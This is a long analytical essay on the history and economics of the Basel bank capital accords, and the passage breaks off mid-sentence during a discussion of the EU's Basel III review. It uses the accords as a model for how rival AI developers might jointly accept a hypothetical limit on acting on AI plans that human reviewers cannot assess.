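# The Basel capital accords as a model for rivals jointly limiting opaque AI plans

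## What bank capital rules limit, and the AI rule they are compared with

The Basel capital accords are international agreements on the minimum capital of banks. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published the first accord in July 1988 on behalf of twelve countries: Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Banks from these countries competed with one another, and a higher capital requirement can lower what a bank's shareholders earn, so each government had a reason to be lenient with its own banks. The twelve countries agreed on a common minimum anyway, and the Committee has since rewritten it twice.

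Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the states they work in, could face a similar choice. An AI system may come up with a plan that works better than any human plan but that nobody can properly check. A developer that declines to act on such plans will perform worse than rivals that do act on them. The accords offer nearly four decades of evidence on when rivals will accept a shared rule that lowers each one's performance, and on whether the rule still constrains them once they have learned to meet it on paper. This evidence is relevant to whether AI rivals could agree to hold back together, but it cannot settle the question.

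### Capital and leverage

*Bank capital and liquidity* (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013), a Bank of England primer, explains that capital is a form of funding and not an asset, though people often talk of banks "holding" it as if it were cash. Shareholders put money into a bank and own whatever remains after it has paid everyone else. Creditors, including depositors, lend it money and expect a fixed sum back. The bank uses money from both groups to fund the same loans and securities.

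*The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues* (Admati and Hellwig 2024) shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a bank has $97 billion of deposits and $3 billion of capital, and holds $15 billion of its assets in cash. If it loses $4 billion on its loans, it has $96 billion of assets against $97 billion of debts, so it is insolvent despite its cash. With $85 billion of deposits and $15 billion of capital, it would still have $11 billion of capital after the same loss.

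Leverage is a bank's total assets divided by its capital. A bank with assets of 100 that earn 5 a year, and debt that costs 4% a year, illustrates how leverage affects shareholders.

| | Capital of 4 | Capital of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 96 | 92 |
| Leverage | 25 | 12.5 |
| Interest on the debt | 3.84 | 3.68 |
| Profit | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| Return on capital | 29% | 16.5% |
| Capital after a sudden loss of 5 | −1 | 3 |

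With capital of 8 instead of 4, the bank makes slightly more profit because it pays interest on less debt, but it spreads that profit over twice as much capital, so its shareholders earn 16.5% instead of 29%. In exchange, the bank can survive a loss of 5, which would destroy it with capital of 4. Losses that large do happen. According to Admati and Hellwig, Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had unacknowledged losses of more than 8% of its assets, which exceeded its capital.

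A bank's failure also harms more than its own shareholders. Banks lend to one another and own one another's shares, so one bank's unpaid debts become another's losses. Protecting the whole banking system is therefore a reason for a stricter rule.

A bank that alone obeys the stricter rule expects to lose customers. To offer its shareholders the same 29% as a rival with capital of 4, a bank with capital of 8 needs a profit of 2.32. It must then earn 6 on its assets, so it has to charge borrowers a full percentage point more than the rival does. Alternatively, the rival could cut its lending rate to 4.5% and still pay its shareholders 16.5%. If every bank must have capital of 8, none can undercut the others by holding less capital.

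Admati and Hellwig dispute that calculation's assumption that shareholders want the same return whatever the bank's leverage. The 29% return partly compensates shareholders for risk. If the assets earn 3 in a bad year, the bank with capital of 4 loses 21% of its capital and the bank with capital of 8 loses 8.5%. If the assets earn 7, the returns are 79% and 41.5%. Shareholders who carry less risk per dollar should accept a lower average return. Under idealised conditions, this lower return exactly offsets the expense of replacing debt with capital, so the mix of the two makes no difference to the total cost of funding. This result is called the Modigliani–Miller theorem.

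Those conditions hardly ever hold, as Admati and Hellwig stress, and the ways they fail explain much of why bankers like debt. Companies can deduct interest from their taxable profit but not returns paid to shareholders. Governments also guarantee deposits, openly or tacitly, so creditors don't charge a fragile bank more for the added risk. (The table's figures depend on such guarantees, since lenders would otherwise surely want more than 4% from the bank with capital of 4.) Both advantages save the bank money at taxpayers' expense. On this view, more capital costs bankers money but costs society little or nothing.

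Officials are less optimistic about the cost of higher capital. In *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee accepts that it pushes up borrowing costs, and weighs this against the benefit of rarer and less expensive crises. On that basis, the committee lowered its capital benchmark for the banking system by one percentage point. The argument also continues in the United States. Admati, Pfleiderer and Seru (2026) wrote to the Federal Reserve in June to oppose proposals that, in their view, would weaken capital rules for the largest American banks. They enclosed a 2010 letter in which twenty finance academics called the return-on-equity objection "a basic fallacy" and asked for capital of at least 15% of total assets.

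For the history of the accords, what banks and regulators believed about the private cost matters more than who is right about the social cost. The regulators of 1988 shared the bankers' view of the private cost. The Basel Committee wrote in *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the text of the first accord, that shareholders' equity and published reserves have "a crucial bearing on profit margins and a bank's ability to compete".

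The 1988 accord had two stated aims, to make the international banking system sounder and to reduce "competitive inequality" among international banks. The Basel Committee has pursued competitive equality, meaning that banks of different countries compete under equally strict rules, in all its work on capital since. Admati and Hellwig think a government should not care whether its banks can compete. They point out that Icelandic and Irish banks did very well in world markets before the crisis of 2007–2009, and both countries ended in disaster. A state can set strict capital rules alone, they argue, just as it sets its own building codes. Esho (2025), in *Just get it done*, a speech he gave as Secretary General of the Committee, was more worried about what governments do in practice. Without a common minimum, he expected a "race to the bottom", in which weaker rules bring growth for a while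 and then bank failures. Admati and Hellwig may well be right about what a government ought to do, but the accord was a response to the behaviour that worried Esho.

### The Committee and its ratio

The central-bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries that had eleven members by 1988, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974. They did so shortly after the West German bank Bankhaus Herstatt failed amid serious disturbances in currency and banking markets. The Committee meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel and has grown, by its own count, to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions. It has no legal power over states or banks, and its decisions "do not have legal force", according to its charter (Basel Committee, 2018). Members decide by consensus and commit to applying the Committee's standards at home, but may go beyond them.

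The 1988 Basel accord requires an international bank to have capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of the bank's assets, each multiplied by a risk weight, which is the percentage of the asset's value that counts when a supervisor calculates required capital. The accord has five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Cash and the debt of governments in the OECD, the organisation of industrial countries, carry 0%. Claims on OECD banks carry 20%, home mortgage loans 50%, and loans to private companies 100%. National authorities may choose to apply the 10% weight, for instance to the debt of their own public bodies.

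Here is a bank with 100 in each of four kinds of asset.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Amount that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Claims on banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Total | 400 | | 170 |

The bank needs capital of 8% of 170, or 13.6. Its total assets of 400 can therefore be about 29 times its capital, and a 3.4% fall in their value would use up all of that capital. The shareholders' own cushion may be even thinner, because the accord requires only half of the capital to be a core of equity and published reserves. The other half may include hidden reserves, general provisions against losses and certain long-term debt that ranks behind other creditors. In this example the core could be as small as 6.8, or 1.7% of total assets.

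Under the accord, how much a bank could borrow depended on what it bought, so there was no single cap on leverage. A bank that held only company loans could reach leverage of 12.5, one that held only mortgages 25, and one that lent only to other OECD banks 62.5. A bank that bought only government bonds needed no capital under the formula.

The Committee knew of the simpler alternative, a gearing ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores what the assets are. It gave three reasons for preferring weights:

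- Weights give a fairer basis for comparing countries whose banking systems have different structures. Where banks mostly hold government debt and mortgages, a flat ratio would demand as much capital as it does where they mostly lend to companies.
- Weights make it easier to bring in commitments that do not appear among a bank's assets. If a bank guarantees a company's debt of 100, the accord treats the guarantee as a loan of 100 and requires capital of 8. A promise to lend 100 to the company, open for more than a year, counts as a loan of 50 and requires 4.
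- Weights do not deter banks from holding liquid or other low-risk assets. Under a flat 8% rule a safe bond would tie up as much capital as a risky loan that pays more, and a bank would be tempted to drop the bond.

There are decent reasons to weight assets by risk. Esho observed that two banks with the same leverage can differ enormously in their chance of failing, and a gearing ratio misses the difference. But the weights dealt with credit risk, the risk that a borrower does not pay, and the Committee left interest-rate risk for supervisors to consider separately. A government bond can lose value when interest rates rise, even if the government repays it in full. Admati and colleagues blame this risk for the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and complain that risk-based rules still treat government securities as riskless.

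Under the first accord, which became known as Basel I, the Committee gave banks until the end of 1992 to reach 8%, with an interim target of 7.25% for the end of 1990. Basel II followed in June 2004 and added supervisory review and public disclosure to the capital requirement. It also gave a larger role to internal models, a bank's own statistical estimates of risk, which supervisors had to approve. After the crisis of 2007–2009, the Committee produced Basel III in two main stages. The December 2010 standards required more and better capital and added a leverage ratio, a minimum of capital against total exposures without risk weights. The 2017 standards introduced an output floor, which limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's capital requirement.

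### A limit on opaque AI plans

The AI rule in the comparison is hypothetical, and its terms are stipulated. An opaque plan is an AI-generated plan that qualified human reviewers cannot judge because they cannot understand its reasons and consequences well enough.

Suppose the operator of an electricity grid asks an AI system how to make winter blackouts rarer. The system might propose paying two gas plants to stand ready on weekday evenings in January, when it forecasts that demand will exceed supply. An engineer can understand this plan, even if he rejects it, because he can compare the forecast with past winters, price the contract and ask what happens if one of the plants breaks down. Now suppose the system instead proposes four thousand small changes to switching settings, maintenance dates and tariffs over eighteen months, along with a simulation in which blackouts fall by half. This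 plan is opaque, even though nobody has hidden anything from the engineer. He can read every line, and each change looks harmless, but he cannot work out why the combination should succeed or what else it would do to the grid, and the simulation supporting the plan comes from the same system that proposed it.

A legibility limit is a rule that either bans AI systems from acting on plans that human reviewers can't understand or caps how much they may do so. A ban would stop the four thousand changes, while a cap might let the operator try them in one district or on a small share of the grid's load. The cap is closer to the Basel accords, which never forbade risky loans and only tied their volume to a bank's capital.

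The capability cost is the performance a developer gives up by obeying the limit. If the contract with the gas plants prevents a fifth of blackouts and the four thousand changes would have prevented half, the capability cost is the difference, three-tenths of blackouts. A developer that obeyed alone would fear losing customers to its rivals, much as the bank with capital of 8 fears losing them to the bank with capital of 4.

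The two rules differ in when they take effect. Capital requirements determine who bears the loss after a loan goes bad, but they don't stop the bank from making the loan. A legibility limit would apply beforehand, by keeping people from acting on plans they cannot assess, but it would do nothing to absorb the losses from a bad plan that reviewers had understood and approved.

The two rules may also differ in who loses from them. If Admati and Hellwig are right, much of what a bank loses under a capital rule is a subsidy from taxpayers. If a legibility limit blocked an opaque plan that would have prevented blackouts, everyone on the grid would lose. Some of the developer's gain from such a plan would come at other people's risk, as a bank's does, because the public would also suffer if the plan went wrong. Still, a legibility limit probably harms society in a way that capital rules may not,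 and its supporters would have to show that the danger of opaque plans justifies that harm.

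## How competing governments reached the 1988 agreement

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep paying its foreign debts. Argentina and Brazil ran into the same trouble. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest American banks had lent the three countries an amount equal to 140% of the banks' capital. A loss of a little over 70% on those loans would have left the banks with no capital. The 1988 accord grew out of the American response to this crisis.

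### Congress's price for the rescue

American officials wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, to lend the debtor countries enough to keep paying the banks. The IMF needed 47% more money for this, and the American contribution came to $8.4 billion. Voters did not want to pay for banks' reckless lending. Congress approved the money but demanded tighter banking rules in return, including higher capital requirements.

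The banks objected because they were already losing business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, and blamed part of the loss on national rules that let those rivals operate with less capital. A stricter rule for American banks alone would increase that disadvantage. Congress responded with the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983. According to Oatley, Congress made higher domestic requirements conditional on completing an international agreement. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura 2005), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with Japanese officials, describes a looser duty to consult foreign regulators and try to reach an agreement with them. On either account, American regulators now had to seek help from foreign regulators to settle a domestic dispute.

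The complaint about Japan had some substance. Since 1954 the Japanese Ministry of Finance had told banks to keep capital equal to 10% of their deposits, but it never enforced this. Tamura calculates that the large commercial banks averaged about 6% in the 1960s and 1970s and about 3% in the early 1980s. In 1981 the ministry tried to write a capital provision into the banking law, but the banks took their objections to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, whose policy committee deleted the provision. So the ministry had wanted better-capitalised banks for years before any foreigner pressed it, but had failed to get them.

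### Three years of slow talks

In May 1984, Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, took Congress's request to his fellow regulators in Basel. One of his staff recalled that they greeted it "with a yawn". They did give Peter Cooke, the Bank of England official who chaired the Basel Committee, a mandate to compare national measures of capital and work towards a common minimum over time, but without a deadline.

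The members were reluctant because each country's definition of capital was tied to its own tax and accounting rules, and any common definition would immediately make some countries' banks look weaker. In 1983 the Committee had sorted what its members counted as capital into five layers. All twelve countries accepted the first, share capital and published reserves. Nine rejected the second, hidden reserves, and five rejected the third, gains on assets that had risen in value. West Germany rejected everything below the first layer.

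The members made more progress on the other half of the ratio, the measurement of a bank's assets. In the early 1980s most European members already weighted assets by risk, while the United States, Canada, Italy and Japan compared capital with total assets. Two developments moved the Americans towards weights. Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, collapsed in May 1984 although its capital was a comparatively healthy 5.8% of its assets. Banks everywhere were also taking on guarantees and other commitments that were not recorded as assets, so a simple ratio left them out. In 1984 the Committee set up a working group, which spent two years classifying these commitments by risk. The group reported in early 1986 but did not say how much capital banks should hold against any of them.

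By the end of 1986, the members broadly agreed on how to measure what a bank had at risk, but not on what counted as capital or how much of it a bank should have.

### The deal between New York and London

In January 1986 the American regulators proposed a risk-weighted capital rule for their own banks. The banks protested that it would handicap them against foreign competitors and American nonbank financial firms. The regulators concluded that they could not get the rule through at home unless other countries adopted something similar. Feldberg, then an official of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave the same reason in *The supervisory implications of financial globalization* (1989), writing that acting alone could have put domestic banks at a severe disadvantage and driven some business offshore.

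Frustrated with the Committee, the Americans looked outside it for a partner and found the Bank of England. The British were interested because they were overhauling the City of London's markets in 1986 and wanted a way to deal with off-balance-sheet commitments. They also disliked the capital standard the European Community was developing, and London banks, like American ones, faced thinly capitalised Japanese rivals.

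William Taylor of the Federal Reserve and Brian Quinn of the Bank of England began negotiating in the autumn. They soon ran into the old problem of how to define capital. The Americans counted certain convertible bonds that the British excluded, and the British counted some kinds of preferred stock that the Americans excluded. Taylor and Quinn put the disputed instruments in a second class, which a bank could count only up to the amount of its undisputed capital. The two countries announced their agreement in January 1987 and invited others to join.

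The invitation carried an implied threat to foreign banks. No large international bank could do without New York and London, and the regulators of both had now agreed on one standard. Tamura reports that Japanese bankers saw a real danger that the United States and Britain would shut them out, which would have been a disaster for their international business. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, cites similar accounts for Germany and France as well as Japan.

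Other disputes of the time made such a threat credible. The economist Edward Kane, who spoke at the same 1989 conference as Feldberg, listed several cases of governments setting conditions on access to their markets. Britain stopped Japan's regional banks from opening branches until British firms got better access to the Tokyo Stock Exchange. France reportedly held up a Japanese bank's application for a Paris branch until Crédit Lyonnais had a seat on the same exchange. These disputes showed Japanese officials that Western governments would use market access to get what they wanted, though none of them concerned capital.

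American bankers also gave their regulators a reason to continue. Ira Stepanian, the president of the Bank of Boston, complained that the January agreement left out Japan, which had seven of the ten largest banks in the world. If Japan stayed outside, American banks would have to compete with Japanese banks that were not bound by the new rule.

### How the threat changed Japan's best reply

The table below illustrates the situation with invented payoffs, where higher is better. The first number in each cell is the joint payoff to the United States and Britain, and the second is Japan's.

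| | Japan adopts the strict rule | Japan keeps a lax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the threat: US and UK strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Before the threat: US and UK lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| After the threat: US and UK strict | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| After the threat: US and UK lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Before the threat, Japan does better with a lax rule whatever the others do. It gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if they are strict, and 2 instead of 1 if they are lax. The United States and Britain face the same choice, so everyone stays lax and gets 2, although everyone would get 3 if all were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

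The threat changes the payoffs in one cell, where the United States and Britain are strict and Japan is lax. Japanese banks lose access to New York and London, which lowers Japan's payoff by 2 points. The United States and Britain gain 1 because their banks no longer lose customers at home to cheaper Japanese competitors. Japan's best reply to a strict rule is now a strict rule, which gives it 3 points instead of 2. Its best reply to a lax rule is still a lax one, because countries without a standard cannot exclude banks for failing to meet it.

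So the threat works only if the United States and Britain commit themselves first. If they do, they can expect Japan to follow, an outcome worth 3 to them rather than the 2 they would get by staying lax. They would then be tempted to relax their own rule to get 4, so Japan also needs reason to believe they will keep it. The 1983 Act probably helped, because American regulators who backed out would have had to explain themselves to Congress.

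Japan gains 1 point from being lax while the others are strict, so any penalty above 1 is enough to make joining the better choice. A concession lowers that threshold. If the terms of the common rule raise Japan's payoff from joining to 3.5, a penalty above 0.5 is enough. Negotiators in 1987 bargained largely over a concession of this kind.

### What Japan asked for

In April 1987 the Committee's members decided to base a common standard on the Anglo-American proposal. The Japanese delegates objected to its treatment of shares. Japanese banks owned large amounts of company stock, recorded at the price they had paid. Many of these shares had since risen enormously in value, and a bank in difficulty could sell some to cover its losses. The difference between the recorded price and the market price is called an unrealised or latent gain. The proposal counted none of it as capital, and Japan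 wanted 70% of it to count.

The Americans and the British replied that share prices moved too much for a paper gain to serve as capital. The Germans opposed broadening the definition of capital at all. Japan was isolated, but its banks did more than a third of the world's international lending, and a standard that left them out would have been of little use to the Americans. The ministry withheld its full commitment until it learned whether the gains would count.

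Early in June, Taylor led a delegation to Japan. The ministry showed him that under the proposal large British banks would score very high, American banks in the middle and Japanese banks extremely low. The ministry then pointed to the ratings of Moody's, an American credit agency, which placed the Japanese banks above most of the American ones. Nine large Japanese banks held the top rating, while J.P. Morgan was the only big American bank that did, and BankAmerica had fallen below investment grade. The argument was weaker than it seemed, because the agencies gave Japanese banks credit for government backing. Even so, Taylor's delegation dropped its blanket opposition and indicated that part of the gains could count.

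Later that month, at a Committee meeting in Brussels, Japan accepted the scheme in principle, and the members settled on two tiers of capital modelled on the Anglo-American ones. In August the Japanese bankers' federation gave up on 70%, saying it could not accept zero but was flexible. Regulators from the three countries met in London on 13 September and agreed on 45%. The figure had some basis, since a Japanese bank that sold its shares would pay 50 to 60% of the gain in tax, leaving roughly 45% to absorb losses.

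During these months the ministry was also negotiating with its own banks. It had lost to them in 1981, but this time it could blame foreigners for the new capital requirements. The banks had no seat in Basel and depended on officials for news of the talks. Officials leaked selectively and warned that the terms might be severe, to get the banks to raise capital early.

The Committee published a full proposal in December 1987, took comments for six months and issued the final text in July 1988.

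### How the text made the bargain acceptable

The accord's two stated aims, a sounder banking system and less competitive inequality, gave each party a benefit it could present at home. American regulators could tell Congress that banks would be safer and tell the banks that their rivals would face the same rule. The rest of the text makes many accommodations for particular countries.

The biggest compromise is in the second tier of capital, which could make up as much as half of a bank's total. The Basel Committee let banks count latent gains on securities there after a 55% discount, which leaves Japan's 45%. If a bank bought shares for 100 and they are now worth 300, it may count 90 of the 200 gain. With enough core capital to match, that 90 supports 1,125 of loans to companies at the 8% ratio. If the shares then fall by a third, to 200, the gain shrinks to 100 and the bank may count only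 45, so this part of its capital halves. The discount reduced the amount at stake but not the volatility that the Americans and the British had complained of, and Japanese banks felt the consequences when the Tokyo market collapsed after 1990.

The Committee also gave examples of other countries' instruments that might qualify for the second tier: long-term preferred shares in Canada, *titres participatifs* in France, *Genussscheine* in Germany, perpetual debt in Britain and mandatory convertible debt in the United States. But it rejected some requests, such as one to count hidden gains on banks' own premises.

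The text also left a number of choices to national authorities:

- They could decide whether to recognise each kind of second-tier capital.
- They could give government bonds a weight of zero or a low weight that made some allowance for interest-rate risk.
- They could weight the debts of their own regional and local public bodies at 0, 10, 20 or 50%.
- They could decide whether a bank had to deduct its holdings of other banks' capital from its own.
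- They could choose between two ways of measuring the risk in swaps and similar contracts.

The Committee expected national discretion to have a negligible effect on the ratios. This is fairly plausible, because several of the choices left to countries only let them be stricter than the common minimum. But the choice of how to treat banks' holdings of other banks' capital was a real concession. When two banks buy each other's shares, both report more capital although no outside money has come in. Some members wanted every bank to deduct such holdings. But Japanese banks held large amounts of one another's shares, and American banks were buying stakes in other banks in the hope that Congress would relax the limits on interstate banking. The Committee left the matter to each country and said only that it did not want banks to swap shares to inflate their capital artificially.

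The Committee also made concessions on timing. Until the end of 1990, it set no formal minimum and asked only that weak banks not let their capital fall further. Some members thought 5% a reasonable first target for these banks. At the start of the transition, a bank could fill up to a quarter of its core capital with second-tier items, and this limit fell to a tenth by the end of 1990. Until the end of 1992, it could also count long-term subordinated debt, which is repaid after other debts, without the usual limit. No regulator had to order a bank to raise money immediately, and banks would not face the full cost of the rule for more than four years.

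The Basel Committee made further adjustments after the comment period and listed them in *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, a note of 11 July 1988. Banking associations in every member country had asked for a clear line between safer and riskier governments. The Committee put OECD members and a few other countries with special IMF lending arrangements in the safer group, while conceding that any such line was arbitrary. The main alternative had been to separate domestic borrowers from foreign ones. But seven of the member countries belonged to the European Community and had promised to treat one another's governments and banks alike, so they would have drawn that line differently from the other members.

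The Committee also extended the 50% weight for mortgages to cover rented housing, because relatively few people owned their homes in some member countries. It rejected changes that would have weakened the emphasis on high-quality capital or upset the competitive balance between countries.

Even then the members did not agree on everything. In a footnote to the accord, one country maintained that only core capital should count and said it would keep pressing the Committee to reconsider. The Committee did not name the country, but West Germany seems the most likely candidate, since it had rejected every other layer of capital in 1983 and opposed a wider definition in April 1987. According to another footnote, one member wanted the lower mortgage weight to apply to more kinds of property loan. The dissenting countries still endorsed the accord. A country that thought the definition of capital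 too loose could apply a tighter one at home, and its objection stayed on record for the next round.

The Committee set the 8% figure without any derivation, "by the seat of the pants", as Cooke later said. Few countries had reason to dispute it, because it was roughly the ratio that better-capitalised banks already had and Japanese officials had expected something between 7 and 9%.

### Why they agreed

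Scholars' accounts of the 1988 agreement differ partly because some explain why the United States wanted an agreement, while others explain why Japan accepted one.

Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, attributes the accord to a combination of market forces, shared knowledge and the leadership of powerful states. The years of committee work support the claim about shared knowledge. Taylor and Quinn could hardly have reached an agreement in a few months if their institutions had still been arguing about whether to weight assets, and they borrowed the idea of tiers from the Committee's 1983 exercise. But shared knowledge cannot explain the two most contested numbers, since Cooke chose one by instinct and the other was a compromise over Japanese shares. It also cannot explain the timing, because the Committee had done most of the technical work by early 1986 and little happened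 until the Americans and the British moved on their own. Kapstein's three causes would fit almost any successful negotiation, but the dates allow some ranking of them. The technical work made a quick agreement possible, and the bilateral deal triggered it.

Oatley and Nabors (1998) offer a harsher reading in *Redistributive Cooperation*. They argue that the accord offered no joint gains, and that American politicians proposed an international rule to solve a domestic political problem and to shift income from Japanese to American banks. In their view, Japan gave way because the United States used its market power to rule out keeping the existing arrangement.

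Much of the sequence fits. The initiative did start in Congress, and in 1987 Gerald Corrigan, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that he put the most emphasis on bringing Japanese capital standards closer to international ones. The payoff table can also express the argument. American rules were already somewhat stricter than Japanese ones, so the starting point was close to the top right cell, where Japan gets 4. The threat ruled out that outcome and left Japan with 3, so Japan lost and the Americans gained relative to where they started.

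Tamura disagrees, arguing that both the Japanese ministry and the Japanese banks regarded the outcome as a success in 1988. The banks had huge unrealized gains on their shares and expected to reach 8% easily. One bank officer planned to advertise the ratio once his bank was well above it. This evidence is weaker than Tamura thinks, because by 1988 the Japanese were comparing the accord with exclusion from New York and London, which would have made nearly any agreement look good. The ministry's defeat in 1981 is better evidence. It had wanted stricter rules before anyone threatened Japan, so at least one Japanese party gained something it had sought for its own reasons. Oatley and Nabors may be right about what the Americans intended but wrong that the accord offered Japan nothing.

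There is also some doubt that the accord could have shifted much income. Kane argued in 1989 that the Americans had misunderstood their rivals. He thought Japanese banks could raise money cheaply because Japanese households saved a great deal, regulators limited competition for deposits, and the stock market valued the banks at up to eight and a half times the capital in their accounts. Higher capital requirements would change none of this. If Kane was right, the accord was a poor way to curb Japanese banks, although American officials may still have thought it a good one.

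David Singer argues in *Capital Rules* (2004) that regulators seek international standards when they are caught between domestic demands for financial stability and competition from foreign firms under laxer rules. This describes the American regulators of 1983 to 1986 almost exactly, and Feldberg's account of their reasoning supports it. It also fits the British fairly well. It does not fit Japan, whose banks were winning the competition and whose public was not yet worried about a crisis. Singer's argument explains which countries will ask for a common rule, but not why the others accept it.

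Simmons argues that the United States, together with Britain, dominates international finance so heavily that it can regulate as it likes and leave others to adjust. The outcome then depends on whether other countries have a reason to copy the new rule, and on how much they would harm the dominant centre if they did not. In her view, both the incentive and the potential harm are high for bank capital. Other countries have a reason to copy because a bank from a laxly regulated country looks like a riskier partner, and a weak foreign bank can drag down the American banks that have lent to it. In such cases, she expects countries to adopt the rule mainly because of market incentives, with international institutions doing little more than spreading information.

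This account is at its best outside the twelve countries. More than a hundred states eventually adopted the standard, by Oatley's count, and most of them had taken no part in the negotiations and had no obligation to follow the result. Applied to 1987, it runs into three difficulties:

- Markets were not punishing thinly capitalised Japanese banks, since Moody's gave most of the large ones its top rating.
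- The United States did not act as a country that could regulate regardless of everyone else. Its regulators proposed a rule in January 1986, met resistance from their own banks and went looking for foreign partners.
- Simmons counts access to the dominant centre's markets as a market incentive. When regulators control that access, however, the incentive is hard to tell apart from political pressure, and the Japanese bankers evidently felt it as pressure.

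The difference between counting none of a bank's share gains and counting 45% of them was large enough that Japan held out for months and the Americans gave way. This is evidence against her further view that once the dominant centre has moved, later negotiations are "merely splitting hairs".

Japan probably accepted the agreement for several reasons. The threat made it harder to refuse, the concession made it easier to accept, and the ministry had its own use for the rule. It is unclear whether Japan would have joined if any one of these had been absent. However, the ministry had tried to act without foreign pressure in 1981 and lost, which suggests that at least the pressure was necessary.

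### The securities talks that failed

In 1988, regulators began negotiating a similar capital agreement for securities firms, which trade and underwrite shares and bonds. They worked through the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the securities regulators' counterpart to the Basel Committee. Feldberg welcomed the effort in 1989 and hoped it would produce a uniform requirement equivalent to the one for banks. The talks collapsed in 1992 when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to endorse a minimum that it considered too low but that British and other European regulators were ready to accept.

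American and British banking regulators had settled their differences before they approached anyone else. Securities regulators in the two countries were on opposite sides, so they could not jointly threaten to shut firms out of both markets. A firm turned away from New York could still do business in London.

The SEC also had less to gain than the Federal Reserve. American bank regulators wanted a common rule to raise foreign requirements towards their own, but the minimum proposed in the securities talks was lower than what the SEC already required. The SEC could have signed and kept its higher requirement, as the Basel accord expressly allowed for banks, but American firms could then have cited the international standard whenever they asked for a cut. The SEC also had nothing like the 1983 Act pushing it towards an agreement. Its refusal is consistent with Singer's argument that regulators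 seek common rules when they are under pressure at home.

Securities regulators had also done less technical groundwork. The Basel accord applied to whole banking groups, including subsidiaries, and bank supervisors had spent years comparing their measures before they bargained over a number. In 1989, as Feldberg pointed out, the SEC did not supervise the parent companies of American investment banks on a group-wide basis, even though those companies conducted some of the riskier business, so there was no American supervisor to apply a group-wide requirement.

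Because these talks lacked so many of the conditions at once, we cannot tell from their failure which one mattered most. But the split between New York and London alone would have ruled out the kind of pressure Japan faced in 1987.

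## Whether governments kept to the accord, and what it cost banks

The 1988 accord took effect only when each government wrote it into its own rules, because it was not a treaty. American regulators issued legally enforceable capital guidelines for all banks. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, they also considered whether a bank could meet the 8% ratio when it wanted to expand, and they added a minimum ratio of capital to total assets. The rule applied to banks in the European Union from the start of 1993 (Schmitz 2005, *The impact of Basel I capital regulation on bank deposits and loans*). Japan set the minimum at 8% for banks with business abroad and 4% for purely domestic banks.

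### Enforcement without a treaty

One of the Committee's founding principles was that "no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision", which Rodríguez quotes in *International Banking Regulation* (2002), a critique of the accords for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. An international bank's home country supervises its business worldwide and applies the capital ratio to the whole group. Otherwise, a group could count the same money twice. Suppose a parent bank raises 8 from shareholders, invests it in the shares of a foreign subsidiary, and borrows 100 to lend to companies. The subsidiary also lends 100 to companies. Each can claim capital of 8 against loans of 100, but the group has only 8 of capital from shareholders against 200 of loans, or 4%.

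Host countries had a way to check that the home supervisor was doing this job. In the United States, the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991 turned the threat of 1987 into a standing legal power. A foreign bank needed the Federal Reserve's approval to open a branch, and the Federal Reserve could refuse if the bank's home authorities did not supervise the whole group. The Federal Reserve Board and Treasury's *Capital Equivalency Report* (1992), which Congress had ordered, compared the Basel standard, the foreign standards that applied to banks operating in the United States, and the American rules. A country could still ignore the accord, but its banks then risked having to persuade American officials that their capital was as good as other banks'.

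Investors and other banks also applied pressure, since they could now compare banks from different countries by one published number. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) reviewed more than 130 papers for the Basel Committee in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, and concluded that the common ratio may have helped markets discipline weak banks. The Committee had designed the accord only for its members' international banks, but UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, observed that its effects soon spread further. By 1999 around 100 countries had adopted it.

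The number of adopters is weak evidence of how strictly each one applied the rule or whether it would adopt the next one. The United States, which had pressed hardest for the first accord, had not fully implemented the second by 2011, according to Lyngen (2012).

### Peer review and the EU's failing grade

In 2012 the Committee began to review its members' rules. For each review, it forms a team of supervisors from other jurisdictions to compare the local rules with the Basel text and estimate how much each difference changes the capital ratios of a sample of banks. The team grades each of 14 components, and the rules as a whole, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. A country cannot make up for rules laxer than Basel's in one area by being stricter in another.

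*The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, judges the review process rigorous. The Committee publishes the assessors' names and the reply of the authorities under review, and a separate team checks the work. Five of the seven members who assessed the United States under a Swiss leader came from the European Commission or EU countries. The team that assessed the EU had a Canadian leader and included an American. The assessors could have agreed to go easy on each other's rules, but evidently did not, at least in Europe's case. However, the reviews cover only the content of the rules, not how reliably supervisors enforce them.

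By December 2014 the Committee had found seven jurisdictions compliant, among them Japan, China and Switzerland. On 5 December it graded the United States largely compliant and the EU materially non-compliant. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) found that the EU met the standard on eight components and largely met it on four. It failed on the other two because its rules favoured certain borrowers:

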